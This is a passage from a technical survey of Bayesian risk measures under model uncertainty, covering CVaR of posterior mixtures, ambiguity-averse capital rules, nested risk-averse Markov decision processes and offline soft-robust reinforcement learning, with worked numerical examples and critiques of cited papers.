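For example, a loss of 100 might have probability 0.2 under one model and zero under another, with equal weight on the two models. CVaR over the worst tenth of cases is 100 under the first model and 0 under the second, so the average is 50. Under the mixture, the loss has probability 0.1, so it fills the worst tenth of cases and the CVaR is 100.

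The average is lower because the worst tenth is chosen separately for each model. Under the safe model, it consists of cases with no loss, which still count for half of the final figure. The mixture's worst tenth contains only cases with a loss, all from the risky model. The proof uses the formula from the stock problem, which gives CVaR as a minimum over a threshold t. Averaging the CVaRs allows a different t for each model, while the mixture requires the same t for all. The average of the separate minima cannot exceed the minimum with a shared t, so the average of the CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of the mixture. The machine of unknown grade, with 60 against 90, was an example of this.

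*Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (Bignozzi, Macci and Petrella, 2017) distinguishes averaging two positions from averaging two distributions. A sensible risk measure should reward the first, because it diversifies a portfolio, but not the second, because it gives a riskier profile. A firm that held half of the risky position and half of the safe one would lose 50 with probability 0.2, and its CVaR would be 50. Averaging the CVaRs thus treats the firm as if it had diversified across the two models, when it actually holds one position in full and doesn't know which.

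Whether the average of the models' risk values is above or below the risk of the mixture depends on the functional. The VaR at the 90th percentile is 100 under the risky model and 0 under the safe one, an average of 50, but the VaR of the mixture is 0 because exactly 90 per cent of cases have no loss. For CVaR and entropic risk, the average is never above the value for the mixture. For the mean, the two are always equal.

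### Four conditions on a capital rule

Van Oosten and Wang ask what a functional should satisfy if it combines a posterior, an attitude to ambiguity and a chosen measure of ordinary risk, such as CVaR. They propose four properties:

1. If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the value is the CVaR under that model.
2. If the decision-maker is neutral to ambiguity, the value is the CVaR of the mixture.
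3. With the same posterior, more aversion to ambiguity never lowers the value.
4. With the same attitude, a more dispersed posterior never lowers the value.

Here, one posterior is "more dispersed" than another if it is more spread out around the same mixture. For a loss that either happens or doesn't in a given year, a uniform distribution on its probability is more dispersed than the posterior after two years with a loss and two without, though both give a predictive probability of one half.

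The smooth ambiguity model has all four properties when the measure of ordinary risk is an expected loss. Van Oosten and Wang prove that it cannot be extended to CVaR by replacing the inner expected loss with CVaR, applying an increasing function ℓ to the result for each model, averaging over the posterior and applying the inverse of ℓ. They require the final result always to equal the chosen measure under some single model, and allow any rule for reducing the posterior to that model that keeps every probability on which all the models agree. If the set of possible states is uncountable, the only measure that meets this requirement is an expected loss with the same ℓ, evaluated under the mixture.

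A variant of the two-model example illustrates the obstacle. Suppose the loss of 100 comes from either a fire or a flood, never both in one year, and each has probability 0.1 under the risky model and 0 under the safe one. For a policy that covers only fire, the two models' CVaRs over the worst tenth average 50, which is the CVaR under a single model with a fire probability of 0.05. The same holds for a policy that covers only flood. For a policy that covers both, the average is still 50, so the single model would need a combined probability of 0.05. No single model can match all three averages, because fire and flood never occur in the same year and their probabilities of 0.05 each must add up to 0.1.

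The average also violates the fourth property. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the average of the CVaRs never rises, and may fall, as the posterior becomes more dispersed. If a bank is sure that the probability of the loss is 0.1, its CVaR over the worst tenth is 100. If it gives equal weights to 0.05 and 0.15, the average is 75, and for 0 and 0.2 it is 50. In the extreme case, where the bank gives a weight of 0.1 to the loss being certain and 0.9 to it being impossible, the average is 10, the same as the expected loss. The mixture is the same in all four cases. A bank that could choose its own posterior would have an incentive to claim less knowledge than it has, which Van Oosten and Wang note would weaken the financial system just when ambiguity is high.

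The two-level objective with CVaR at both levels doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example with a rare cost of 100 under one model and a certain cost of 90 under the other, it gave 90 over the worst half, while the mixture gave 91. So a decision-maker who is supposed to dislike ambiguity would hold less capital than one who is neutral to it, which the second and third properties together rule out.

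### A worst case over reweighted posteriors

Van Oosten and Wang's remedy uses the same reweighted posteriors as their method for misspecification, with CVaR as the final step. Let π be the posterior, and choose a continuous, increasing and concave function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The decision-maker considers every reweighting π′ that satisfies

π′(B) ≤ g(π(B)) for every set B of models,

forms the mixture for each of them, and takes the highest CVaR among these mixtures. If g(x) = x, the only permitted weights are those of the posterior, and the result is the CVaR of the mixture. If g(x) is the smaller of x/u and 1, with u between 0 and 1, no set of models can have more than 1/u times its original weight. A smaller u means more aversion to ambiguity.

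This construction has all four properties. Suppose the weights can at most double, and CVaR covers the worst fifth of cases. The value is 50 for a bank that is sure of a loss probability of 0.1, 75 for equal weights on 0.05 and 0.15, and 100 for equal weights on 0 and 0.2. The average CVaR is 50 for all three. In the example with costs of 100 and 90, the same limit on the weights gives 91.1 when CVaR covers the worst half. Oddly, the worst reweighting slightly lowers the weight on the model with the certain cost of 90, because this makes the rare cost of 100 more likely.

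For computation, Van Oosten and Wang reduce the search over reweightings to an average over part of the posterior. With the cap of 1/u, the worst-case CVaR is

min over t of { t + (1/s) CVaR_u( E_θ[max(X − t, 0)] ) },

where the CVaR inside the brackets is over the posterior. The firm draws many values of θ, computes the expected excess over t for each, averages the highest share u of them, and then looks for the best t. Unlike the two-level objective, this uses the same t for every model.

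They give a similar formula for VaR, in which the capital is the x at which the probability of exceeding x, averaged over the worst share u of the posterior, equals the target. For the insurer with ten years of exponential losses, a target of 1 per cent and weights that may double, the capital is 6.92 times the average recorded loss, compared with 5.85 from the mixture. At that level, 96 per cent of the mixture's tail probability comes from the half of the posterior with the highest mean losses, so doubling the weight of that half almost doubles the chance of failure. This is roughly the capital that the mixture would require for a target of 0.5 per cent, and over repeated samples the insurer fails 0.52 per cent of the time.

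Van Oosten and Wang also test the method on two assets that have the same distribution under the mixture. The first asset's distribution is known, but the second's mean is uncertain. Under CVaR over the worst 5 per cent, an equal split is best for an investor who is neutral to ambiguity. As aversion to ambiguity grows, the best portfolio shifts towards the first asset until it holds nothing else. If every model gives a position the same distribution, its value doesn't depend on g, so it carries no surcharge for ambiguity.

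The surcharge disappears as the posterior concentrates. Van Oosten and Wang prove that, for bounded losses and under continuity conditions, the worst-case CVaR converges to the CVaR under the true model. The outer objective converges to the expected cost, which makes it unsuitable for setting capital. The remedy can't help with lognormal losses, however. The mixture is always among the permitted distributions, so if its CVaR is infinite, the worst-case CVaR is too. Regulators also have to choose g, and the four properties determine only the direction in which capital should move, not the amount.

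### When the mixture is already the worst case

Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, prove that for some functionals the highest risk over a family of models can equal the risk under the mixture, so the gap seen with CVaR disappears. They assume that a small change in the parameter changes the probability of every event only slightly, and they exclude a set of parameter values that has zero prior probability.

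Their result relies on functionals that follow an ordering. If every outcome that is impossible under one model is also impossible under a second, the second model's risk can't be higher. Two models with the same possible outcomes must therefore have the same risk, whatever probabilities they give. The largest possible loss is one such functional. In the two-model case, it is 100 under the risky model, 0 under the safe one and 100 under the mixture, so the mixture has the same risk as the worst model. Ordinary CVaR, VaR and the mean lack this ordering. For example, CVaR over the worst fifth of cases is 100 under the risky model but only 50 under the mixture.

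Cuchiero and colleagues can include CVaR by redefining the risk of each model. They start from the reweightings that define the CVaR of the mixture and, for each model, keep only those that give no probability to outcomes the model rules out. For CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes, these reweightings raise the probability of the loss from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The risky model now has a risk of 50 instead of 100 and the safe model has a risk of 0, so the mixture's risk of 50 again equals the larger of the two. The new definition guarantees this equality, but a regulator who thinks the risky model might be true would still want capital of 100.

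Under a functional with this ordering, an insurer's capital requirement also stays the same however many years of records it collects, provided the data are possible under every model. Bayes' rule then changes the models' weights but rules none out, so the old and new mixtures agree on which losses are possible.

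## Repeated decisions that also produce data

While an insurer sets its capital from existing records, a gambler who plays six rounds of the same game, or a stockist who orders every week, collects new records along the way and can use them to adjust later decisions. A plan for such a problem has to specify an action after every possible result. A decision-maker who uses a risk functional other than the mean may also want to abandon the plan partway through.

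### States, actions and beliefs

The standard model of a repeated decision is the Markov decision process. At each stage the decision-maker is in some state s, such as the stock on hand, and picks an action a, such as the amount to order. Chance then determines the cost and the next state s′, with transition probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state at each stage. If the probabilities are known, the decision-maker can find the policy with the lowest expected total cost by working backwards. Let V_t(s) be the lowest expected cost from stage t onwards. Then

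V_t(s) = min over a of E[cost now + V_{t+1}(s′)].

This works because the best action in a state does not depend on how the decision-maker got there. That is no longer true when θ is unknown, because earlier outcomes are evidence about θ. The usual solution is to add the posterior to the state, which Michael Duff developed in 2002 as the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A gambler's state is then the money left and the posterior for the win rate. For a stockist with exponential demand and a Gamma prior, it is the stock on hand, the number of periods observed and the total demand so far. Each outcome changes both parts of the state, so the policy can account for what the decision-maker will learn from future outcomes.

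The extended problem is usually too large to solve exactly. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, in which the agent plans as if the current posterior will never change, acts, updates the posterior and plans again.

### A plan the gambler abandons

Suppose the share of red balls in an urn is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal weight on each. Someone will draw two balls, putting the first back before drawing the second, and a gambler must pay 100 if the colours differ. The gambler uses the outer objective, with CVaR over the worse half of the posterior.

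The chance of different colours is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either share, so the bet's value is 48 before the first draw. If the first ball is red, the weight on a red share of 0.6 rises to 0.6. The gambler now loses if the second ball is black, so the expected cost is 40 if the red share is 0.6 and 60 if it is 0.4. The worse half of the posterior consists of the full weight of 0.4 on the 0.4 share and a weight of 0.1 from the 0.6 share, so the value is (0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 40)/0.5 = 56. By symmetry, the value is also 56 if the first ball is black.

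The gambler will therefore refuse to pay 49 to cancel the bet before the first draw, but will pay 50 to cancel it afterwards, whichever colour is drawn. This wastes 1 for certain, which the gambler could have predicted.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a version of this example that takes the worst case over the two shares and gets 48 today and 60 tomorrow. They call a measure time consistent if any cost that is at least as risky as another in every state tomorrow is also at least as risky today. If a measure fails this test, the decision-maker can't work backwards, because the action that looks best tomorrow may not be the one that today's plan requires. The mean passes, as does the entropic risk of the total cost under the mixture.

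### A functional at every stage

In *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, Yifan Lin, Yuxuan Ren and Enlu Zhou restore consistency by applying the functional afresh at each stage, to the posterior at that stage. Their recursion is

V_t(s, μ) = min over a of ρ_μ( E_θ[ C_t(s, a, ξ) + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) ] ),

where μ is the current posterior and μ′ is the posterior after the outcome ξ. With a single stage this is Bayesian risk optimisation, and with the mean as ρ it is Duff's model.

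The recursion is time consistent because later costs affect today's value only through V_{t+1}, which is the quantity the decision-maker will minimise tomorrow. If one continuation has a lower value than another in some states and a higher value in none, monotonicity ensures that its value today is no higher. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) also cites the recursive form as an advantage of nesting the functional rather than applying it once to the total cost.

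The nested value of the bet on two colours is 56 today because it will be 56 after either colour is drawn. So the gambler cancels at once for 49 and has no reason to change the plan later. But the gambler then pays 49 to avoid a bet whose expected cost is 48 under every model they consider possible. The recursion allows this because it can shift weight towards the 0.4 share after a red ball and towards the 0.6 share after a black one, although the urn stays the same.

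### Does caution compound?

Lin and colleagues compare the nested value with a static one, which applies CVaR once to the expected total cost. In their displayed inequality, the nested value is at least as large as the static one, but the sentence after it reverses the comparison. The inequality follows because the CVaR of later costs is never below their average. It requires the static calculation to draw later outcomes from the mixture given the data so far, instead of from the same θ as the earlier outcomes.

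That condition matters when a gambler pays 100 for each red ball in two draws from an urn whose red share is 0.25 or 0.75. With equal weights on the two shares and CVaR over the worse half, the nested value is 143.75. The static value is 131.25 if the second draw comes from the mixture, but 150 if both draws come from the same urn. Nesting therefore adds caution when different values of θ are harmful at different stages, as in the bet on two colours. When the same θ is harmful throughout, the nested value can be lower than the static one, because the decision-maker expects to learn.

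A higher value is a more pessimistic assessment and doesn't by itself indicate better or worse results. Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to worried about "overly conservative" assessments, because nesting VaR produces extreme quantiles of extreme quantiles. Iancu and colleagues also show that repeating the same functional does not always give a higher value than applying it once, even for CVaR.

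The danger is greater when the functional also covers the randomness of each outcome. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, allow this by applying the two-level objective at every stage. Suppose a machine is known to be sound, with a 0.1 probability of breaking down each year, and the owner plans for six years. The recursion of Lin and colleagues gives the expected cost of 60, since no uncertainty about θ remains. An inner CVaR over the worst tenth treats a breakdown as certain every year, so the nested value is 600, a total with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. CVaR over the worst tenth of the six-year total is only 217. An owner who wants protection at that level would need a much milder CVaR at each stage.

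### An approximation for CVaR

The posterior can vary continuously, so solving the recursion directly requires a fine grid of possible posteriors. Lin and colleagues avoid the grid by writing CVaR as a minimum over a threshold. With the thresholds for all stages fixed, each plan corresponds to a function of θ, and the plan's value is the posterior average of that function. The best value is the lowest of these averages. But the number of functions grows very quickly, because a plan can prescribe a different next action after each outcome.

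The approximation keeps only one function per action at each stage. To do so, it chooses the next action once for all outcomes, but separately for each θ. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards from the last stage, computing the functions for the current thresholds.
2. Average the first-stage functions over the posterior and take the lowest average.
3. Estimate how this value changes with each threshold, and move the thresholds downhill.

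If the costs and transitions are convex in the state and action, the approximate value is convex in the thresholds.

Ignoring the outcomes makes the computed cost too high, and letting the next action depend on the true θ makes it too low. The approximation doesn't seem to be an upper bound on the exact value in general, though Lin and colleagues state that it always is. Suppose the share of red balls in an urn is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal weight. A gambler sees one ball, then guesses the colour of a second and pays 100 if wrong. With CVaR over the worst 60 per cent, the exact value is 23.3, but the approximation gives 10, which is the cost for someone who already knows the urn. In the betting problem that Lin and colleagues tested, the approximate value exceeded the exact one by up to 33 per cent, depending on the prior.

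### Tests on betting and stock

In that betting problem, a gambler plays six rounds and stakes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each. A win pays twice the stake, so betting is worthwhile if the win rate exceeds one-third. The gambler starts with ten past results and a uniform prior over six win rates from 0.1 to 0.9. In the stock problem, a manager with room for 15 units orders in each of six periods, paying 4 for each unit left over and 6 for each unit short. Demand is Poisson with a true mean of 12 and is capped at 20, and the manager has ten past observations.

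Lin and colleagues computed policies for 100 independent datasets and evaluated each under the true parameter. Each cell gives the mean cost, with the variance across datasets in brackets. Negative costs are winnings.

| Rule | Betting, win rate 0.45 | Betting, win rate 0.55 | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −6.30 (26.5) | −17.95 (34.2) | 84.4 (54.2) |
| Nested CVaR, worst 60%, exact | −8.82 (9.9) | −17.83 (8.2) | 81.6 (5.2) |
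| Nested CVaR, worst 60%, approximate | −8.26 (11.4) | −17.16 (6.5) | 83.6 (12.8) |
| Nested worst case | −2.38 (7.0) | −4.25 (4.5) | 83.3 (3.5) |
| Static worst case | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.8 (0) |

The approximation took 5 seconds for the betting problem and under 4 minutes for the stock problem, compared with 66 seconds and 49 minutes for the exact recursion.

A gambler who knew the win rate was 0.45 would stake 5 in every round and have a mean cost of −10.5. The plug-in gambler does the same on 60 of the datasets. On the other 40, the estimated win rate is below one-third, and the plug-in gambler never bets. On those datasets the nested gambler also starts by not betting, but learns from later rounds and begins to bet.

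The comparison with the plug-in rule overstates the case for CVaR. Ten results at a win rate of 0.45 should be this misleading only 27 per cent of the time, so the plug-in gambler was unlucky. More importantly, the plug-in gambler ignores the results of the six rounds. If a gambler with the same prior updates it after every round and minimises the plain average, the mean cost is about −9.5 and the variance about 5. Even if 40 of 100 datasets were misleading, the figures would be about −9.0 and 7. Both pairs of figures are better than the nested CVaR results. In this problem, the benefit therefore seems to come from the prior and from learning, while the risk aversion costs money. The stock results have the same confound, although the drop in variance from 54.2 to 5.2 is striking.

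More past data also removes most of the difference between the plug-in rule and the exact nested CVaR. With 100 past results and a win rate of 0.45, their mean costs are −9.45 and −9.26, and their variances are 9.9 and 7.5, respectively.

The nested worst case did better than the static one, which Lin and colleagues credit to nesting. But an exact nested worst case would never bet either, because no finite series of wins and losses reduces the weight on a win rate of 0.1 to zero. The bets probably come from the grid of posteriors, which rounds weights to multiples of 0.1.

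Ma and colleagues report similar advantages for their more general model in a spread-betting problem. Its results vary less than those of standard risk-averse and distributionally robust models, particularly with few past records.

### One CVaR for the total cost

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, also add the history to the state, but they apply CVaR once, to the total cost under the mixture. Their example is an automated taxi that faces unknown traffic each day and may also be delayed by red lights. A very slow journey usually involves both heavy traffic and red lights, and the delay matters to passengers whatever its cause.

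In the dual form, an adversary may multiply the probability of any complete history by at most 1/s. Rigter and colleagues show that the adversary can divide this factor between making bad models more likely and making bad outcomes more likely within each model. With s = 0.2, for example, it could double the weight of a bad model and multiply the probability of a bad sequence of outcomes under that model by 2.5. The nested objective of Lin and colleagues lets the adversary reweight the models but not the outcomes within each model.

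To find a policy, Rigter and colleagues treat the problem as a game against this adversary and search a tree of moves, concentrating on the promising ones. They test the method on a betting game in which a gambler starts with 10 units and can stake up to 10 in each of six even-money rounds. The prior for the win rate has a mean of 10/11, with about 80 per cent of its weight above 0.9. Each of the 2,000 test games draws a new win rate from this prior. The table converts final wealth into losses from the initial 10 units.

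| Objective | CVaR, worst 3% | CVaR, worst 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.00 | −7.07 | −49.36 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10.00 | −10.09 | −36.84 |
| CVaR, worst 3% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CVaR, worst 3%, win rate fixed at 10/11 | 10.00 | −0.45 | −5.72 |

The last row shows what goes wrong when a risk-averse gambler plugs in the mean win rate. At that rate, six losses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1.8 million, but under the prior the probability is 1.9 per cent, because one loss makes the next more likely. A gambler who uses the whole prior and protects against the worst 3 per cent hardly bets at all. Protecting against the worst 20 per cent improves the CVaR at that level by 3.0, about two standard errors, but reduces average winnings by 12.5.

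In one test, a car must cross a town with four types of road. If the cost is defined as 80 minus the published reward, minimising the mean cost gives an average of 29.8 and a CVaR of 58.5 over the worst 20 per cent. Minimising that CVaR instead lowers it to 52.2 but raises the average to 41.7.

Rigter and colleagues keep the policy to its original plan, as the static objective requires, by adding the current risk level to the state and updating it after each outcome according to how much of the budget the adversary has used. This is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail for choosing one, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, where they list this method among those whose claimed optimality doesn't hold.

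For example, a gambler is equally likely to face a certain cost of 40 or a choice between a certain cost of 80 and a fair coin toss that costs 100 or nothing. CVaR over the worse half of outcomes is 80 if the gambler would choose the certain 80 and 70 if they would choose the coin toss. The recursion gives 65, which no policy achieves, because it lets the gambler choose after the adversary has divided its budget between the two situations, although the adversary can respond to the gambler's policy.

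Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to inconsistent requirements on the risk levels. They also give a problem in which no single policy on the extended state is optimal for every initial level, and recommend computing a separate policy for each level of interest. Methods that extend the state with the accumulated cost instead of the risk level avoid the error, though Hau and colleagues note that practitioners have considered them inefficient. The test results in the table remain valid because they measure what the policies achieved, but better policies may exist.

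### When actions determine what is learned

The gambler in the experiment by Lin and colleagues sees the result of every round, including those without a bet. In other problems, the data often depend on the action. A gambler may learn about a slot machine only by playing it, and a shop that records sales but not unmet demand learns more about demand when it holds more stock. A cautious decision-maker who avoids such actions can miss the evidence that would make caution unnecessary.

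Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, address this by using a quantile of the posterior as the functional at each stage and changing its level over time. When outcomes are measured as costs, their method starts with a high quantile and gradually lowers it, especially for actions it has rarely tried in a given state. A low quantile is optimistic, so it makes uncertain actions attractive. As in the one-period stock problem, the effect of any fixed quantile shrinks like 1/√n. Song et al. prove that the total loss compared with always using the best policy, averaged over the prior, grows roughly like the square root of the number of decisions, so the loss per decision goes to zero.

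An earlier algorithm in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a separate bonus for rarely tried actions. Song and colleagues object that such bonuses are largest at the start, when caution matters most. Their own method is not time consistent in the sense of the nested recursion, because each new plan assumes a risk level that the decision-maker will later change.

### Paying for data before acting

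Data can be worth buying if some results would lead to a different action. Suppose the machine of unknown grade is sound with probability 0.8, and its owner can rent a replacement for 30 a year. The expected yearly cost is 10 for a sound machine and 50 for a faulty one, so an owner who learned the grade from an inspection would use a sound machine and replace a faulty one.

| Objective | Cost without inspection | Cost with free inspection | Most the owner would pay |
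|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Nested CVaR, worst half | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Nested CVaR, worst fifth | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Moderate risk aversion doubles the value of the inspection, but stronger risk aversion reduces it to zero. An owner who considers only the worst fifth of the posterior rents the replacement without inspecting. The machine is faulty throughout that fifth, so an inspection would not change the decision.

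The result changes if the owner averages over the possible findings of the inspection and applies CVaR only to the decision that follows. The average cost with inspection is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, compared with 30 without it, so the inspection is worth 16. This calculation can mislead too, because it can assign value to an inspection that doesn't affect the decision. If the replacement costs 60, the owner will use the machine whatever the inspection finds. Yet the CVaR is 50 without inspection and averages 18 with it, so the inspection appears to save 32.

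Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, also average over the results but avoid this trap. The cost J(g) of an action g is known in their method, and θ only affects whether the action is safe. For an experiment d that produces the result y, the later decision has the cost

J*(y, d) = min over g of J(g), subject to ρ[c(g, θ)] ≤ 0 under the posterior given y,

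where c is positive if the action breaks a safety limit. The best experiment minimises the average of J* over the possible results. Data therefore help only if they allow a cheaper action that still meets the limit.

Experiments are usually designed to maximise the expected information about all the parameters. Go and colleagues compare this with choosing the experiment that most improves the later decision. In their epidemic example, a health authority can count infections on one day before setting quarantine rates. A count on day 5 gives the most expected information, but the expected cost of quarantine is close to its lowest for a count on any of days 7 to 11, whether the safety limit uses a probability of 90 per cent or CVaR over the worst tenth. In a drug-dosing problem, a blood test at hour 17 gives the most expected information. A test at any time between about hours 15 and 23 leads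 to a dose close to the lowest, and their search for the lowest dose settles on hour 22.

The exact width of these windows is uncertain. Each posterior has only 40 samples, so CVaR over the worst tenth depends on about four of them. When a case has no safe action, Go and colleagues assign it the average cost of the cases that do, which may hide differences between measurement times. The qualitative result is more convincing because it has a clear explanation. A measurement can reveal a lot about parameters that have little effect on the decision.

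The method compares ways of taking a single measurement but doesn't include the measurement's cost. To decide whether to measure at all, the health authority would have to weigh the expected saving in quarantine costs against the cost of the measurement and any harm from waiting for it.

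## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of records

A hospital that writes a chemotherapy protocol from past patients' files can't try out doses, and a factory may have only old breakdown logs from which to set a maintenance schedule. Computer scientists call learning a policy from such fixed records batch or offline reinforcement learning. The planner gets no new records before fixing the policy, but the policy can still prescribe different actions for different states of the patient or machine. How much this helps depends on whether the unknown transition probabilities stay the same over time.

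### One grade for good, or a new one every year

The machine is sound with probability 0.8 and faulty with probability 0.2. Under a *constant model*, its grade is unknown but never changes. Under a *redrawn model*, its grade is redrawn independently each year with the same probabilities. Both models give a breakdown probability of 0.18 in any single year, but the probability of a breakdown in both of the first two years is 0.058 under the constant model and 0.032 under the redrawn one.

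Suppose the planner can rent a replacement for the second year for 30. Under the constant model, a breakdown in the first year raises the weight on "faulty" to 0.56 and the expected cost of keeping the machine for another year from 18 to 32. The best policy is to rent after a breakdown and otherwise keep the machine. Its expected two-year cost is 35.6, compared with 36 for always keeping the machine. Under the redrawn model, a breakdown doesn't change the expected cost of the second year, so the planner should keep the machine either way. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) makes the same point about chemotherapy. A patient's current state is evidence of how that patient responds to treatment, but a planner who assumes a redrawn model can't use it.

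An error in an estimated probability stays the same every year, so the constant model is the natural one for estimation error. The redrawn model suits something that varies, such as the weather in each growing season. Planners often use the redrawn model for estimation error anyway because it is much easier to compute with. With that model, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the machine got there, and the planner can work backwards from the last year using average transition probabilities.

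When the model is constant, one policy has to do well across several possible models. If the policy may depend only on the current state, the best action in one state depends on the actions in all the others, because they determine how often each model leads to that state. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, and that earlier exact methods could handle only small cases. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, test a different exact search, partly on when to repair a deteriorating machine. If the policy may depend on the whole history, the planner can add the posterior to the state, as in the Bayes-adaptive model, but this makes the state space very large.

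The repair example comes from Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), which assumes a constant model and uses a percentile criterion. For costs, the planner compares policies by the level that expected cost stays below with, say, 95 per cent posterior probability, and chooses the policy with the lowest level. This is the outer objective with VaR. Delage and Mannor find that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the criterion by taking the worst case over a set of models.

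More recent methods for large problems differ in how they use the posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) optimises the posterior average without adding caution. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts an uncertainty set around the estimated value of each action, which helps most when the records cover some actions poorly. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of holding the posterior fixed while the policy runs, because the policy then loses its ability to adapt.

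### Soft-robust objectives

Lobo and colleagues object that the percentile criterion ignores both the average cost and the size of the costs beyond the percentile. They propose a *soft-robust* objective, which for costs is

(1 − λ) E_post[H(π, θ)] + λ CVaR_s[H(π, θ)],

where H(π, θ) is the expected total cost of policy π under θ. This is the outer objective with a mixture of the mean and CVaR as its functional. With λ = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst fifth of the posterior, the machine's value for one year is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 50 = 34. In the dual form, every model must keep at least a share 1 − λ of its posterior weight and can have at most 1 − λ + λ/s times that weight. The faulty grade can therefore go from 0.2 to 0.6, which again gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34.

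A randomised policy can outperform every deterministic one. If each of two treatments fails under a different model, choosing between them at random evens out the expected loss across the models. For the same reason, an ambiguity-averse gambler likes to choose the colour of a bet by tossing a coin. Lobo and colleagues point out that randomising treatment outside a medical trial may be unethical, and their exact method searches only deterministic policies.

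The constant model also corrects the forecast. If the prior is right and λ = 0, the optimiser's curse disappears, as it does for an investor who ranks funds by their posterior means. When λ is higher, the true cost is on average no higher than the forecast. Lobo and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with a problem with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 recorded transitions. Forecasts based on raw frequencies were consistently too optimistic. Planning with the posterior-mean transition probabilities reduced the bias slightly, and averaging the costs over constant models removed it.

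For larger problems, they approximate their objective in two steps:

1. For each permitted reweighting of the posterior, replace the constant models with one averaged model.
2. Let the worst reweighting differ from state to state, so that the planner can work backwards.

The averaging does little harm if the policy visits each state about as often under one model as under another, and separate reweightings do little harm if the same models are bad in every state. However, the theoretical guarantee on the error from averaging is weak. If yearly costs lie between −C and C and the discount factor is γ, the error is at most γC/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between two models in discounted visits to the states. With γ = 0.9, that difference can reach 20, but the bound is informative only if the difference is below about 2.2.

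Lobo and colleagues test the method on a farmer who chooses among 5 pest-control actions after counting trapped pests, with 300 recorded transitions. The policy for the average model has the best mean but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The soft-robust policies offer better combinations of mean and CVaR than earlier percentile methods. But the test averages over the fitted posterior, which assumes exponential pest growth, while the simulated pests follow a logistic model, so it measures how well the algorithms optimise their objective, not how the farmer would fare. In a cancer simulator, a higher λ improved CVaR on the 100 models used for planning, but the pattern did not fully hold on 50 new ones. This is unsurprising because CVaR over the worst tenth depends on only 10 of the 100 planning models.

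"Soft-robust" has several meanings. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) uses it for a worst case with a penalty on distance from a reference model, which is equivalent to a convex risk functional at each stage. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a plain average over models, which the paper reduces to planning with the average transition probabilities.

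That reduction holds only if the model is redrawn over time. Suppose a broken machine has an even chance of returning to service each year, and a working one breaks down with probability θ. In the long run, the machine is out of service for a share θ/(θ + 0.5) of the time, which is 16.7 per cent for a sound machine and 50 per cent for a faulty one. The posterior average of this share is 23.3 per cent, but plugging in the average θ of 0.18 gives 26.5 per cent. Even a planner who cares only about averages therefore needs to know whether the machine's grade is constant.

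*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) maximises the average return subject to a limit on the entropic risk of the expected return across models. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the physics is deterministic but uncertain, the method cuts the variance by more than half with little loss of average return. A method that guards only against random outcomes does no better there than a risk-neutral one. The paper's asset example is less convincing, because the method rejects an asset with a mean return of 4 and a standard deviation of 6 in favour of one with a mean of 3 and a guaranteed minimum of 1. Both distributions are known, so an objective that considers only expected returns under each model should choose the first. The algorithm seems to have treated each simulated return as a separate model, as nested sampling does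 with one simulation per θ.

### Entropic risk in two layers

The outer objective doesn't protect a planner from bad luck under the right model. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR* (short for risk-averse soft-robust), cover both dangers with a single functional. They use entropic risk, written here as ρ_η, because applying it to the whole distribution of costs gives the same result as applying it within each model and then across models:

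ρ_η(ρ_η(X | θ)) = (1/η) log E[exp(log E[exp(ηX) | θ])]

= (1/η) log E[E[exp(ηX) | θ]] = ρ_η(X).

Probability theorists call this the tower property. It holds whether the model is constant or redrawn, but only if both layers use the same η, so it rules out a separate aversion to not knowing the model. The mean also has this property, but VaR, CVaR and EVaR don't. The same calculation separates this year's outcome from later ones, which a planner needs to do to work backwards.

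Discounting complicates the recursion because entropic risk doesn't scale with the size of the cost. Pulling a factor γ out of it changes the risk level:

ρ_η(γX) = γ ρ_γη(X).

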